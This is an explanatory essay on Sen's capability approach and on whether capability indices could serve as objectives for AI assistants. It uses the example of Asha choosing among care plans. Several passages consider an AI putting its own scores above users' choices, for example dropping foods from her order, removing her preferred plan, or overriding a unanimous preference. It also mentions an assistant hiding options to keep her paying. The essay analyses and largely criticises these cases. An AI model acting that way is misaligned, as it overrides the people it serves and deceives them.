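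The ICECAP-A weights come from a survey of 413 members of the British public, which Flynn and colleagues report in *Scoring the ICECAP-A capability instrument* (2015). Each person read descriptions of lives, with one level for each attribute, and picked the best and the worst thing about each life. In the basic statistical model for such choices, every level of every attribute has a value v, and the chance that someone picks level j as best and level k as worst is proportional to e^(vⱼ − vₖ). Researchers find the values that best explain the choices and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Respondents valued escaping the lowest levels more than reaching the highest.

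Members of the public had more influence here than they did over the poverty index. But they answered separately and didn't have to defend their choices, so the process fell short of the public reasoning Sen wanted. The weights are also averages, so even if Asha values autonomy more than attachment, attachment will count for more in her score.

The form has no question about whether she can walk to the shops. Her poor mobility would affect her score mainly through her answer about independence, and if she has got used to staying indoors, she may say that she is completely independent. Adaptive preferences can therefore distort a questionnaire about capability much as they distort one about satisfaction. Because the weights are based on what people picked, they may also bring preferences back into a measure meant to do without them.

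## Whether valuing capabilities depends on preferences after all

ICECAP-A's designers let preferences back in, but Sumner argued in *Utility and Capability* (2006) that every capability theory faces the same difficulty. It has to explain what makes one functioning more valuable than another, and Sumner thought any explanation would turn it into a familiar kind of theory of wellbeing.

### Sumner's dilemma

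The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People's functionings are countless, and some matter much more than others.
2. So a list of someone's functionings doesn't tell us how well her life is going until something settles how valuable each one is.
3. Either her own valuing settles this, or a standard independent of her attitudes does.
4. If her own valuing settles it, the theory is subjective, like the happiness and desire theories that Sen rejects.
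5. If an independent standard settles it, the theory is objective, and someone has to defend the standard.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny. Asha can hum, shuffle cards and wear a hat, and losing any of these abilities would matter much less than losing the use of her legs. Sen agrees that we have to value functionings. We ranked R above K without weights because R gives Asha more of all three functionings in the table, but someone first had to decide to include those three and leave out her privacy.

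One might reply to step 3 that both sources of value could count. In London and Heidari's model, a person ranks ways of living by her own life plan, while society sets minimum levels for certain basic capabilities. The two can conflict, since someone may value a life that takes her below a minimum. London and Heidari generally let her choose it, but they think society can reasonably prohibit some very dangerous activities, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear.

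By Sumner's definition, a mixed theory of wellbeing would be subjective, because it depends partly on the person's attitudes. This protects step 3 but weakens step 4, because a mixed theory needn't be much like the theories Sen rejects. Sen's complaint about happiness was that a person can be happy while going hungry. If Asha's attitudes only set the weights, they can make her poor mobility count for less, but they can't raise her mobility score from 3 to 7.

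Step 5 requires a defence but doesn't show that none exists. Nussbaum bases her defence on dignity. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) says there is much to recommend aligning AI with an objective conception of human interests, and that capability measures have won some agreement across cultures. Such agreement might be evidence that a list is correct. But if the agreement makes the list correct, then the list depends on people's attitudes after all, mostly those of people who have never met Asha.

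### Reflection and public scrutiny

Sen responded in *Reason, Freedom and Well-being* (2006), in the same volume of the journal *Utilitas*. One of his replies is that valuing is reflective in a way that desiring is not. Asha can want a third biscuit without thinking it is worth having. A woman who has given up hoping for an education may still believe, when she thinks about it, that education is worth having.

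Requiring reflection separates Sen's view from theories that rely on whatever people happen to want, but subjective theories can require it too. Sumner's theory, for example, counts happiness as wellbeing only if it is informed and autonomous. Reflection may also fail to undo people's adaptation to their circumstances. Jansson discusses Sen's example of a woman who rejects the value of education in a society that bans it for women. She may be protecting herself from disappointment, or she may sincerely not value education, and Jansson asks whether it would be elitist to assume she is protecting herself.

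Sen's other reply is that people can examine one another's valuations in public. He compares our judgements of society to our impression, from the earth, that the sun and moon are the same size. We correct that impression by learning how far away each one is, and we can correct a judgement about justice by learning how things look to people in other positions. Asha might think differently about R after talking to neighbours who had got their strength back at her age.

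But suppose she listens to everyone and still disagrees. If the public's conclusion determines what is good for her anyway, it is a standard independent of her attitudes. If it is only advice, what she herself values determines what is good for her. Public discussion can improve the judgement in both cases, but it doesn't remove the choice in step 3.

Sen's procedure also favours personal autonomy, as Jansson points out, and so rules out tradition, authority and religion as ways of deciding what to value. If Asha stayed at home because her church expected it of a woman her age, Sen would want her to examine that expectation, but she might think it a mistake to do so.

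Sumner therefore seems right that capabilities don't give us a third kind of theory of wellbeing, alongside subjective and objective ones. Facts about what people can do can still be useful, but someone who uses them to judge Asha's life must also rely on her attitudes, other people's attitudes or an objective claim about what is good for her.

### Whether "reason to value" lets evaluators overrule people

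In *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire*, the economist Robert Sugden (2006) compares Sen with the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Both believed that freedom is an important part of wellbeing and that desires can be a poor guide to it because they adapt. According to Sugden, Sen therefore values a person's freedom to choose what she has reason to desire, and looks to democratic politics for a collective judgement about what that is. Mill values her freedom to act on her own desires, whatever they are, provided resources were fairly distributed to begin with. Sugden sides with Mill and sees no need for a collective judgement about what is ultimately valuable in life.

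The danger is that society or a theorist might decide what is best for people and restrict their liberty accordingly. Suppose a committee concludes that Asha has no reason to value staying at home. An evaluator who counts only options she has reason to value will then give {R, K} the same score as {R}. An AI that maximised this score could remove K, her favourite option, without lowering the score.

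Qizilbash (2011), in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, concedes that this criticism succeeds if we read Sen's approach narrowly. But he points out that Sen would also criticise the approach on that reading, for leaving too little room for liberty. He thinks the criticism is weaker on a broader reading. Sen has written that rules and procedures may matter as well as freedoms and outcomes, so he could object to removing K even if Asha's capability score stayed the same.

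Qizilbash also defends Nussbaum, whom Sugden had cited as evidence. Nussbaum follows Mill in letting people act on any desires they have as long as they don't harm others, which partly answers the central part of Sugden's criticism. Qizilbash adds that both Sen and Nussbaum recognise that applying their ideas could lead to illiberal restrictions. The development scholar Séverine Deneulin thinks that applying Sen's approach will be paternalistic, because officials will end up using a list and will usually aim at functionings.

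Deneulin's worry seems especially relevant to an assistant that handles someone's shopping. A researcher who gives Asha's diet a low score doesn't stop her from buying cake, but an assistant that uses the same score can leave the cake out of her order.

Sugden's alternative still requires someone to say what a fair distribution of resources is. Equal incomes would give a disabled person nothing extra for a wheelchair. If we think she should have more, we need to judge how much it matters that she can't get about, which is a judgement about the value of a functioning. Mill's position would then still need some collective judgements, though fewer than Sen's.

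### Putting capability scores where utilities stood

Suppose we had weights that everyone accepted and used them to give each person a single capability score. We could then judge a society by adding up these scores or by looking at the lowest one. Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, argue that this would keep the form of the theory Sen was attacking. They call that form "formal welfarism", and it has two stages:

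1. Define a measure of each person's advantage, aᵢ.
2. Combine the measures into a judgement of the whole society, W(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

Utilitarians use utility as the measure and combine by adding. A capability theory of this kind replaces the measure and leaves the rest alone. It isn't welfarist in Sen's sense, because capability isn't utility, but it obeys a constraint with the same structure as before:

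If Cᵢ(x) = Cᵢ(y) for every person i, then x and y are equally good.

Here Cᵢ is person i's capability score. Suppose a council can improve the buses in Asha's district either after consulting the residents or by decree, and everyone's score would be the same either way. The constraint makes the two options equally good. We could give the residents extra points for having been consulted, but that treats consultation as a benefit to them, while they may think the council owed it to them whether or not they gained anything.

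Sen and Williams complained that utilitarians treat people as mere locations of utility. Baujard and Gilardone say that under a capability theory a person becomes a "container" of capability instead. They think letting the public choose the weights doesn't fully solve this if an expert has already decided to measure only capability. People who deliberated freely might prefer something else, such as a combination of freedoms and a certain level of utility.

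They conclude that Sen's own theory of justice is about agency and public reasoning, and that he introduced capability mainly to show that utility was inadequate. As evidence they cite an interview in which Sen thumped the table and said, "I'm not a capability theorist!" When they asked how to operationalise capability, he said it was like asking Mill how to operationalise liberty. They also mention Sen's case of three children who want the same flute: one can play it, one has no other toys and one made it. Sen shows that who should get it depends on whether we look at utility, resources or effort, and he doesn't use capability to decide.

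This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Baujard and Gilardone's. They hold that capability's role is purely "heuristic", a step in an argument, but Sen also said in the interview that a theory of justice can't be based on capability alone, which allows capability to be an important part of one. Gilardone (2016), in *Amartya Sen*, reports that Sen accepted in his Nobel lecture that real opportunities could replace happiness in the usual formal framework, although he didn't develop the idea. In lectures on freedom and preference in 1991, he did formal work on opportunity but carefully avoided the word "capability". Baujard and Gilardone admit that his writings on this subject are often confusing.

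If Baujard and Gilardone are right about Sen, an AI trained to maximise a fixed capability index would not be carrying out his ideas, however good the index was. Sen told them that the demand for "operationalization" is a demand for solutions without debate, and a trained system applies its objective many times a day without debate. On this reading, developers who wanted to follow Sen would have to let the people affected challenge the objective, including the decision to measure capability at all. Baujard and Gilardone think that such participation prevents paternalism. It does not seem to be enough, because Asha could take part, lose the vote and have to live with an index she rejects.

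### Where preferences enter an AI objective

A designer who wants an AI to promote capabilities must choose which functionings to include, weight them, and find data from which to learn both the selection and the weights. People's preferences and feelings can affect the objective at each step.

Preferences can enter openly through the choice of functionings. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes measures of flourishing as success criteria for AI. It starts from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's six domains: happiness and satisfaction, health, sense of purpose, character, relationships and finances. If the six counted equally, a sixth of Asha's score would depend on how happy and satisfied she was, and that part could recover as she got used to being housebound. The paper also calls for substitute indicators that people can track in real time. If a company used how often she returned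 to its assistant as a sign of good relationships, her score would partly reflect how she chose to spend her evenings.

Weights can depend on preferences even when the list includes no mental states. Some existing measures of a capability set use its volume, the space its options fill when each functioning has its own axis, and treat all functionings symmetrically. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) drops this symmetry so that a person's own values can affect the result, but leaves how to find out those values to later work. Counting options wouldn't necessarily avoid preferences either, since the economist David Kreps showed in 1979 that many rankings of option sets can be represented by preferences a person might have later.

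Asking people for their weights also raises the question of when to ask. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that what helps people flourish under scarcity may differ from what helps them under abundance. Asha would probably give nourishment more weight during a food shortage than in an ordinary year.

The third way preferences enter is through the training data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an idealised judgement as a list of qualities, z₁ to z_K, with non-negative weights w₁ to w_K. For a chatbot's answer, the qualities might be accuracy, coherence and politeness. The same structure would fit nourishment, mobility and company. But RLHF data consist only of comparisons, so a developer has to infer both the qualities and the weights from preferences.

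With many annotators, the result also depends on whom the developer asks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a score pooled from their comparisons reflects how the developer sampled people and fitted the model, rather than a neutral "human preference". Suppose 60 annotators always favour a plan with more mobility over one with better food, and 40 always favour the reverse. If each person contributes the same number of comparisons, mobility wins 60% of them and gets the higher score. If the developer collects twice as many from each person who favours food, mobility wins only 60 out of every 140, or 43%, and food gets the higher score, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

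A developer can use preferences as data without making them the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that preferences can serve as proxies for our values because we construct them from those values. A developer who treats Asha's choices as evidence can discount a choice she made because someone had wrongly told her that exercise was dangerous for her. To do so, the developer needs other evidence of what matters to her, such as the reasons she gives.

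### Asha's weights and her ranking of the plans

Suppose the assistant asks Asha how much each functioning matters to her, instead of which plan she wants. It then multiplies each functioning's score by the weight she gives that functioning and adds up the results. The table shows two possible sets of answers, the second of which she might give after years of getting used to staying indoors.

| Weights for nourishment, mobility, company | K | D | R | Order |
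|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2 | 54 | 72 | 82 | R, D, K |
| 6, 1, 1 | 42 | 60 | 55 | D, R, K |

Her weights determine whether D or R ranks higher, which the functionings alone could not do. An assistant that leaves the final choice to her can also use them to decide which of the two to offer. But adaptation can still affect the result, since lowering her weights for mobility and company is enough to put D first.

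K comes last in both rows, as it would with any positive weights. So if we replace Asha's ranking with her weights, her favourite plan can't win, even though every weight came from her. If we used the RLHF rule to learn the weights from her ranking, and didn't allow negative ones, the best fit would be zero for all three. That would imply that she didn't care about eating, getting about or seeing people. Negative weights could fit her ranking perfectly, but they would imply that she wanted less of each.

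It is much more likely that the list leaves out something she cares about. Suppose she wants to run her own day. An assistant in her kitchen would disrupt that, and a timetable of exercises would disrupt it more. We can add running her own day as a fourth functioning with a weight of 4 and keep the other weights from the second row.

| Plan | Nourishment (×6) | Mobility (×1) | Company (×1) | Running her own day (×4) | Total |
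|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 78 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 76 |
| R | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 67 |

The order is now K, D, R, which matches Asha's ranking. If we added the functioning and chose its weight only to get this result, we would have rebuilt her preference utility under another name. If we added it because being in charge of one's day is good for people whether or not they care about it, we would need to defend that claim. Sen would presumably want us to add it because Asha, after thinking and talking about it, says it matters to her and can explain why.

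The assistant learns more from that last answer than from Asha's ranking, even though the answer also relies on her attitudes. It suggests a version of R in which she decides when and how to exercise. If this raised her score for running her own day from 3 to 8 and changed nothing else, the plan would score 87 and beat K. The assistant could then offer it to her, which it would have had no reason to do if it knew only that she had put R last. If she also turned this version down, either the weights would still be leaving something out or she would be making a mistake by her own standards, and the assistant couldn't tell which from the scores.

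## Conflicts between capability objectives and unanimous preference

An AI that values capabilities for their own sake will sometimes favour an option that everyone affected would reject. Asha's case shows this for a group of one, since an AI that scored only her nourishment, mobility and company would never choose K. Such conflicts can also arise with many users, although large groups hardly ever agree. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) defend their 2001 theorem, which implies that any continuous objective of this kind must go against a unanimous preference in some possible case.

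### The Kaplow–Shavell theorem

Under the Pareto principle, one option is better than another if everyone prefers it. Roberts's version of the welfarism theorem allowed facts other than utility to break ties. Kaplow and Shavell's continuity condition rules out even this tie-breaking by requiring that a small enough change in the amount of some good change the evaluation only slightly.

Suppose an AI manages services for everyone in Asha's building and can either keep a retraining programme like plan R open to all the residents or close it. None of them would join, and none cares about having the option, so each has the same utility either way. The AI's objective follows Sen in valuing options that people turn down, and it scores the open programme at 10 and closure at 6.

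A third option is to close the programme and give each resident £1 a week. If each £1 a week for everyone adds 0.1 to the score, this option gets 6.1. All the residents prefer it to the open programme, because they lose nothing they care about and gain £1 a week. The AI still keeps the programme open, and would do so for any weekly payment below £40.

The proof works the same way for any continuous criterion F that depends on more than utilities:

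1. Because F uses other information, there are two states, x and x′, that give each person the same utility although F(x) > F(x′).
2. Give everyone in x′ a small extra amount of a good they all want, and call the result x″.
3. By continuity, if the amount is small enough, F rises by less than the gap between F(x) and F(x′). So F(x) > F(x″).
4. Everyone has more utility in x″ than in x′, and therefore more than in x. They all prefer x″, but F ranks x higher.

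The argument holds whatever the other information is, so a better capability index would have the same problem. Kaplow and Shavell explicitly apply it to the view that social decisions should focus on capabilities instead of utilities.

How worrying the result is depends on what the utilities measure. If they measure preferences, the AI overrides what everyone wants. If they correctly measure wellbeing, it leaves everyone worse off, which is much harder to defend.

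### Rules that put unanimity first

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment with the same title, accept the proof but deny that it establishes welfarism. The proof covers one society at a time, with one set of utility functions, while welfarism as social choice theorists define it also requires the same rule for combining utilities in every society. Suppose an AI gives Asha's utility double weight because she has trouble walking, and in another building, where everyone is fit, it weights all residents equally. Within each building it judges options by utilities alone and never goes against a unanimous preference, but it chose the weights based on whether residents have trouble walking. Ruling out such methods requires further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence.

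Kaplow and Shavell agree but think this is irrelevant to the principles they were attacking. People who believe that the punishment should fit the crime want that principle to affect decisions within their own society. Similarly, a designer who wants Asha's mobility to count directly wants it to affect the choice between K and R, and weighting her utility more heavily wouldn't achieve that.

One can also reject continuity. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, constructs a rule that entitles everyone to the fairest option but ranks another option higher if they would all prefer it. If the capability score is the standard of fairness, the AI keeps the programme open when the alternative is closure with no refund, but closes it when each resident would get a one-penny refund. If even one resident would miss the programme more than she would value the refund, it stays open.

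Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that such a trivial change should alter the whole basis of a decision. Chang answers that the penny determines whether anyone has to lose for the sake of others, and that fairness matters when someone does. Some purely welfarist rules are also this sensitive to small changes. Leximin, for example, ranks utilities of (3, 5) above (3, 4), but if both people in the second state gain 0.01, it ranks the resulting (3.01, 4.01) above (3, 5).

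This is a good defence of the rule as an ideal, but an AI would have only estimates of what people prefer, and a small error about one resident could reverse its decision. Although Chang regards such errors as a practical problem that shouldn't affect our choice of ideal, a designer has to deal with the errors as well as choose the ideal.

### Sen's two readers

Sen had reached a similar conflict from the opposite direction. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) combines the Pareto principle with a very modest form of liberty, in which at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options. Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, a prude and a lewd man.

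| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| Lewd reads it | 3rd | 2nd |
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |

Prude would hate reading the book, but he would hate Lewd's enjoyment of it even more. Lewd would like to read it, but he would get more pleasure from Prude's discomfort. This leads to three judgements:

- Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it, because that is Lewd's decision and he wants to read it.
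- Nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it, because that is Prude's decision and he doesn't want to.
- Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it, because both men prefer that.

Each option is worse than one of the others. Sen saw something central in the idea that a community can't reject preferences all its members share. But he found the Pareto principle unacceptable as a universal rule, because it applies regardless of what people's preferences are about. Prude and Lewd agree only because each cares more about the other man's reading than about his own. Sen considered the principle a weak form of welfarism, since it makes all other information unnecessary when people's rankings coincide.

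Adopting a different account of freedom may not avoid the conflict. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that Philip Pettit's republican account is formally very similar to Sen's and faces a version of the same paradox.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed keeping the Pareto principle and letting people waive their rights. Lewd could promise to leave the book alone if Prude promised to read it. Sen replied that Lewd might be unable to make sure Prude read it, and that the two men might not want such a deal if they believed in minding their own business. Chang points out that if either man refuses the deal, they no longer both prefer the swap, all things considered, and the conflict disappears. Sen answers that both might still be happier with the swap. So the disagreement depends partly on whether "prefer" refers to what people would choose or to what would make them happier.

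An AI could easily confuse a predicted preference for an outcome with consent to it. An assistant serving both Prude and Lewd might predict from their ratings that both would be more satisfied if Prude read the book, and start reading it aloud to him. That would give them the outcome of Gibbard's deal without the consent that justified it. The assistant should suggest the swap and let either man refuse.

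Gibbard's solution and Chang's rule also make the ranking of two options depend on a third. Suppose the book is in a language that Lewd can't read. Then either Prude reads it or nobody does, and the second is better. If Lewd finds a dictionary, Prude reading it becomes the best option, because Prude would now agree to read it to keep it from Lewd. Chang thinks this is reasonable, since the threat that Lewd will read the book gives Prude a new reason to waive his right. In an AI system, though, a company could use this to change what the AI chose by adding an option that the AI never picks.

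### Comparing people who value different things

An AI with many users also has to judge which of them are worse off, and they may disagree about what matters. Sen suggested an "intersection approach", which ranks one person's situation above another's only when all the relevant weightings agree. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, show that this approach still conflicts with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences, even though it gives no ranking where the weightings disagree.

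To see how the conflict can arise, suppose an AI arranges escorted outings and visits for Asha and her neighbour Tom. Asha values an outing as much as three visits, and Tom values a visit as much as three outings, so the AI uses these two weightings. It also accepts a mild principle of equality, under which moving an outing or a visit from one person to the other is an improvement if the first person is better off by both weightings before and after the move.

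| Schedule | Asha: outings, visits | Tom: outings, visits | Value to Asha | Value to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6 | 1, 5 | 18 | 16 |
| B | 3, 6 | 2, 5 | 15 | 17 |
| C | 5, 1 | 6, 4 | 16 | 18 |
| D | 5, 2 | 6, 3 | 17 | 15 |

B is better than A, because it moves an outing from Asha, who has more of both, to Tom. C is better than B, because they both prefer it. D is better than C, because it moves a visit from Tom, who now has more of both, to Asha. But A is better than D, because they both prefer it, so the AI's ranking is circular.

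Each transfer takes three points from the giver and gives the receiver only one. If Asha and Tom had the same weights, a transfer would leave their combined total unchanged and a unanimous improvement would always raise it, so this circle couldn't occur. In *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) prove a similar result about transfers of goods. They conclude that anyone who insists on the Pareto principle must radically revise how egalitarian principles work.

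Plausible requirements for comparing people's standards of living can conflict even without the Pareto principle or any concern for equality. *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2007) shows that two such requirements, weak dominance and minimal relativism, can't both hold if the comparisons are transitive and continuous. Under weak dominance, a person who has more of some functionings than another person, and no less of any other, is at least as well off, whoever the two people are. Under minimal relativism, differences in people's values or in their communities' norms must affect the comparison at least somewhat.

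Asha is better off with 4 outings and 2 visits than with 2 outings and 4 visits, and for Tom it is the other way round. We can write these bundles as (4, 2) and (2, 4), and treat the numbers as weekly averages so that they can vary slightly. Taking 0.1 off each number in the bundle that suits a person better doesn't change which one that is. So:

1. Asha with (3.9, 1.9) is better off than Asha with (2, 4).
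2. Asha with (2, 4) is at least as well off as Tom with (1.9, 3.9), by dominance.
3. Tom with (1.9, 3.9) is better off than Tom with (4, 2).
4. Tom with (4, 2) is at least as well off as Asha with (3.9, 1.9), by dominance.

By transitivity, Asha with (3.9, 1.9) is better off than Asha with (3.9, 1.9), which is impossible.

Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *Liberal Resourcism*, would give up dominance, although Sen has endorsed an even stronger version of it. They imagine one person with 100 oranges and 1 apple who cares almost exclusively about apples, and another with 99 oranges and no apples who cares almost exclusively about oranges. Dominance implies that the first person is better off because they have more of both fruits, which seems wrong if we should be neutral between their tastes.

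They propose comparing people only where one person's values mirror the other's. Asha with (4, 2) is exactly as well off as Tom with (2, 4), because outings play the same role in her life as visits do in his. This avoids the contradiction, but few people's values mirror each other this way, and the method can't compare anyone else.

### What an AI serving many users would have to give up

A designer might tell an AI to do whatever everyone prefers, and to expand people's capabilities when people disagree. Pattanaik and Xu (2008) show in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* that instructions of this form can't produce a ranking that is both transitive and continuous. They treat as special cases the Kaplow–Shavell theorem, where the main criteria are utilities, and their own earlier result, where the main criteria are functionings.

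This matters for training because a neural network that scores outcomes usually gives very similar outcomes very similar scores. An AI that maximised such a score and gave capabilities independent weight would have to violate the Pareto principle in some possible case. The designer could instead use one of Chang's simpler rules, which discards any option that everyone likes less than some other available option, then applies the standard of fairness to the rest. This AI would satisfy the Pareto principle, but its choices would be sensitive to small errors about users' preferences and to which options were on the list.

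If the AI also has to decide who needs help most, it must give up dominance, ignore differences in what people value, or leave many pairs of people unranked. Ignoring those differences may be reasonable for a service that provides only food and emergency care, since nearly everyone needs these, but it is less reasonable for an assistant that decides how people spend their days.

### When an AI could override a unanimous preference

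The Pareto principle applies only if everyone affected agrees. If all the residents of Asha's building want the AI to block a path that the neighbours use, the AI can refuse without violating the principle, because the neighbours would object. An AI that learned only from its own users' ratings wouldn't distinguish agreement among its users from agreement among everyone affected.

Refusing is also easier to justify when people misunderstand their options. Kaplow and Shavell assume that people fully understand how each option affects them. The residents who say they would never use the retraining programme may not have thought about what they would want after a bad fall. If they would keep it once they understood the risk, the AI would be overriding their stated preference in favour of their informed one. Chang notes that anyone who dislikes such intervention is objecting to the use of informed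 preferences, not to the Pareto principle.

Adaptive preferences are harder to handle because people may keep them even after learning the facts. A whole community can accept a serious deprivation, as Nussbaum's example of the women without clean water suggests. To discount their agreement, a designer would need evidence of harm, such as illness from the water, in addition to a low capability score, because the score is built on the assumption that the missing option matters.

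The case for overriding people is weakest in the original example if the residents are well informed, will never want the programme and affect nobody else by closing it. Keeping it open would then cost each of them up to £40 a week for an option that has no value to any of them. An AI unsure whether they were well informed could explain how the programme might help after a fall and ask them again. If they all still wanted the money, it should close the programme.

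## AI standards based on functionings and capabilities

An assistant that explains the retraining programme before accepting the residents' answer needs a standard for which effects on their lives are worth explaining. Several researchers have tried to set one by naming what an AI should help people do and be.

An early discussion is *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, in which the philosopher Iason Gabriel of DeepMind compares six possible targets for an AI: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her objective interests, and moral values. Objective interests appeal to him partly because an AI that promoted them wouldn't help people harm themselves. But he finds them incomplete. Stealing may be in someone's interest, and punishing an innocent scapegoat may be in a society's interest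 if it averts violence, yet an AI should do neither. Interests also don't settle whose needs come first. Gabriel therefore prefers moral principles selected by a fair process, and keeps human interests as a rough limit on what an AI may do.

He also pointed out that reinforcement learning suits theories in which the goal is to maximise something. It is less clear how to train a system on a theory that requires only that everyone have enough, as Nussbaum's thresholds do.

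### London and Heidari's model of assistance

London and Heidari build such thresholds into Sen's model, in which a person can reach a set Q of lives, each described by a list of functionings b. They add two ways of judging those lives:

- r(b) records how much access a life gives her to each basic capability, for which they use Nussbaum's ten. A list of minimums, θ, may be lower for someone with a profound disability but doesn't depend on her wealth or her society.
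- v(b) records how well a life serves each of her own goals, once she has considered them with good information. It has a separate score for each goal, so it doesn't assume that she would trade every goal against every other.

They distinguish v from u, which stands for passing preferences. Choosing by u is harmless when someone picks a pencil, but they call it a breakdown of agency when the choice is momentous and u conflicts with v.

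These measures pick out two parts of Q:

Q* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ}

M = {b in Q : no other life in Q beats b}

Q* contains the lives that meet every minimum. M contains the lives she might have reason to choose, where one life beats another if it serves at least one of her goals better and none worse.

Suppose an interaction with an AI changes Q to Q′ and Q* to Q*′. It is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

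- Basic minimum: if Q* contained any lives before, Q*′ must contain at least one.
- Life plans: for every b in M, there must be some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b).

The basic minimum is deliberately weak. An AI could satisfy it while removing many acceptable lives from a person's options. The life-plans condition protects every life in M unless the AI replaces it with one that serves all her goals at least as well.

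To confer a meaningful benefit, it is enough for an interaction to pass either of two tests:

- Real freedom: for every b in Q* there is some b′ in Q*′ with r(b′) ≥ r(b), and for at least one b there is some b′ with r(b′) > r(b).
- Life plans: for every b in M there is some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b), and for at least one b there is some b′ with v(b′) > v(b).

Here ">" means higher on at least one score and lower on none. A smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for her phone may fail both tests, and London and Heidari would call the convenience a weak benefit.

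To apply the model to Asha, suppose that the minimum is 5 for nourishment, mobility and company, and that her two goals are to run her own day and to have company.

| Plan | Nourishment, mobility, company | Meets every minimum? | Her goals: own day, company |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 6, 3, 3 | No | 9, 3 |
| D | 9, 3, 3 | No | 4, 3 |
| R | 7, 7, 6 | Yes | 3, 6 |

Her current set is {K}. Imposing R would lift her above every minimum, but it would remove K and leave her with much less control of her day, so the life-plans condition forbids it. The same condition forbids imposing D. Offering R as an extra option is permissible, and it gives her access to a life that meets every minimum, even if she declines it. D doesn't meet every minimum and serves neither of her goals better than K does. Under the model, it is therefore better to offer R and let her refuse it, which we couldn't conclude from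 her capability sets alone.

This depends on where we set the minimums. If each were 3, K would already meet them, and London and Heidari would then generally judge any help by her goals. Neither D nor R serves those goals better than K, so offering them wouldn't count as a meaningful benefit.

The real-freedom test also needs some revision. It requires an improvement on a life already in Q*, but Asha's Q* starts out empty, so R fails if we read the test literally. London and Heidari clearly want R to pass, because they say the most significant benefits lift people above a minimum they couldn't reach before. Conversely, if someone's Q* already contains a better life and a worse one, an AI that does nothing passes the test.

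London and Heidari offer the model as a common vocabulary for experts in AI and in ethics. They don't intend anyone to put it into computer-readable form and automate compliance with it, which they expect would raise serious ethical and technical problems. The model describes a single moment and treats v as fixed, so it can't represent Asha gradually losing her ability to cook under plan D, or her goals shrinking to fit a housebound life.

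### Paternalism, coercion and domination

London and Heidari allow some paternalism. In their example, a man who means to go uptown is so absorbed in conversation that he boards a downtown train, and his friend pulls him off. They consider this justified because it meets four conditions: the friend knows what the man would choose by his own values, the man is unaware of a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the intervention is proportionate.

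An assistant that is already talking to someone can usually just tell her the fact, so it would rarely meet all four. London and Heidari add that anyone who intervenes is likely to misjudge the other person's values. They are more comfortable with restrictions people request for themselves. For example, Asha might ask her assistant to disconnect scam calls because she knows she finds them hard to resist.

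They describe five ways in which an interaction can depart from assistance:

| Departure | What the other party does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Restricts her options for her own good without meeting the four conditions | Her daughter installs a monitor for safety, although Asha cares more about privacy |
| Coercion | Threatens to worsen her options without any right to do so | A company says it will lock her out of her shopping account unless she shares her medical records |
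| Deception | Shapes what she knows so that she chooses what the other party wants | The assistant hides plan R so that she will keep paying for D |
| Exploitation | Uses her for someone else's material gain | The assistant steers her to overpriced shops that pay its maker |
| Domination | Has enough power to get its way whatever she values | A company that controls her news steers her vote |

Domination is the broadest category and includes unjustified paternalism and exploitation. Coercion and deception are common means to all three. Serious cases shrink or worsen M, which violates the life-plans condition, and some also leave Q* empty.

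Exploitation is harder to fit into a capability standard, because an unfair offer can add an option that someone accepts freely and with full information. London and Heidari answer that being treated fairly is part of the capability for affiliation, so an unfair deal can put a person below the minimum for that capability. But applying this minimum requires a theory of fair exchange, which their model doesn't provide.

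### Auditing what a tool assumes about its users

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, define the ethics of AI as the study of its impact on Nussbaum's central capabilities. They look for problems in the conversion factors that designers take for granted. One of their examples is a widely used American algorithm that estimated patients' health risks from past spending on their care. It wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Spending indicates need only among people who can get treatment, so the designers had in effect assumed that everyone had access to healthcare.

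Ratti and Graves propose an internal audit with four steps:

1. The developers document how they built the tool.
2. Software flags the passages that deal with conversion factors or make assumptions about them.
3. Ethicists or social scientists compare those passages with research on what users need in order to benefit.
4. The auditors and developers discuss how to change the design.

They illustrate it with an imaginary tool that selects people with diabetes for deliveries of healthy meals. Designers who assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave will fail people in insecure housing. Missing test results also need careful interpretation, since a patient may have been unable to reach the clinic or may have been monitoring herself at home.

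The illustration covers only health, although Nussbaum wants every central capability protected. Plan D might pass a health audit because it improves Asha's diet, without anyone checking whether she can leave the house.

Governments can also use capabilities to judge AI without examining how a system works. Ratti's *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) cites a 2019 United Nations roadmap that assesses AI against existing development goals and human rights, with particular attention to poorer countries. UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, considers how AI could widen or narrow what people can do, and argues that this depends more on human choices than on the technology.

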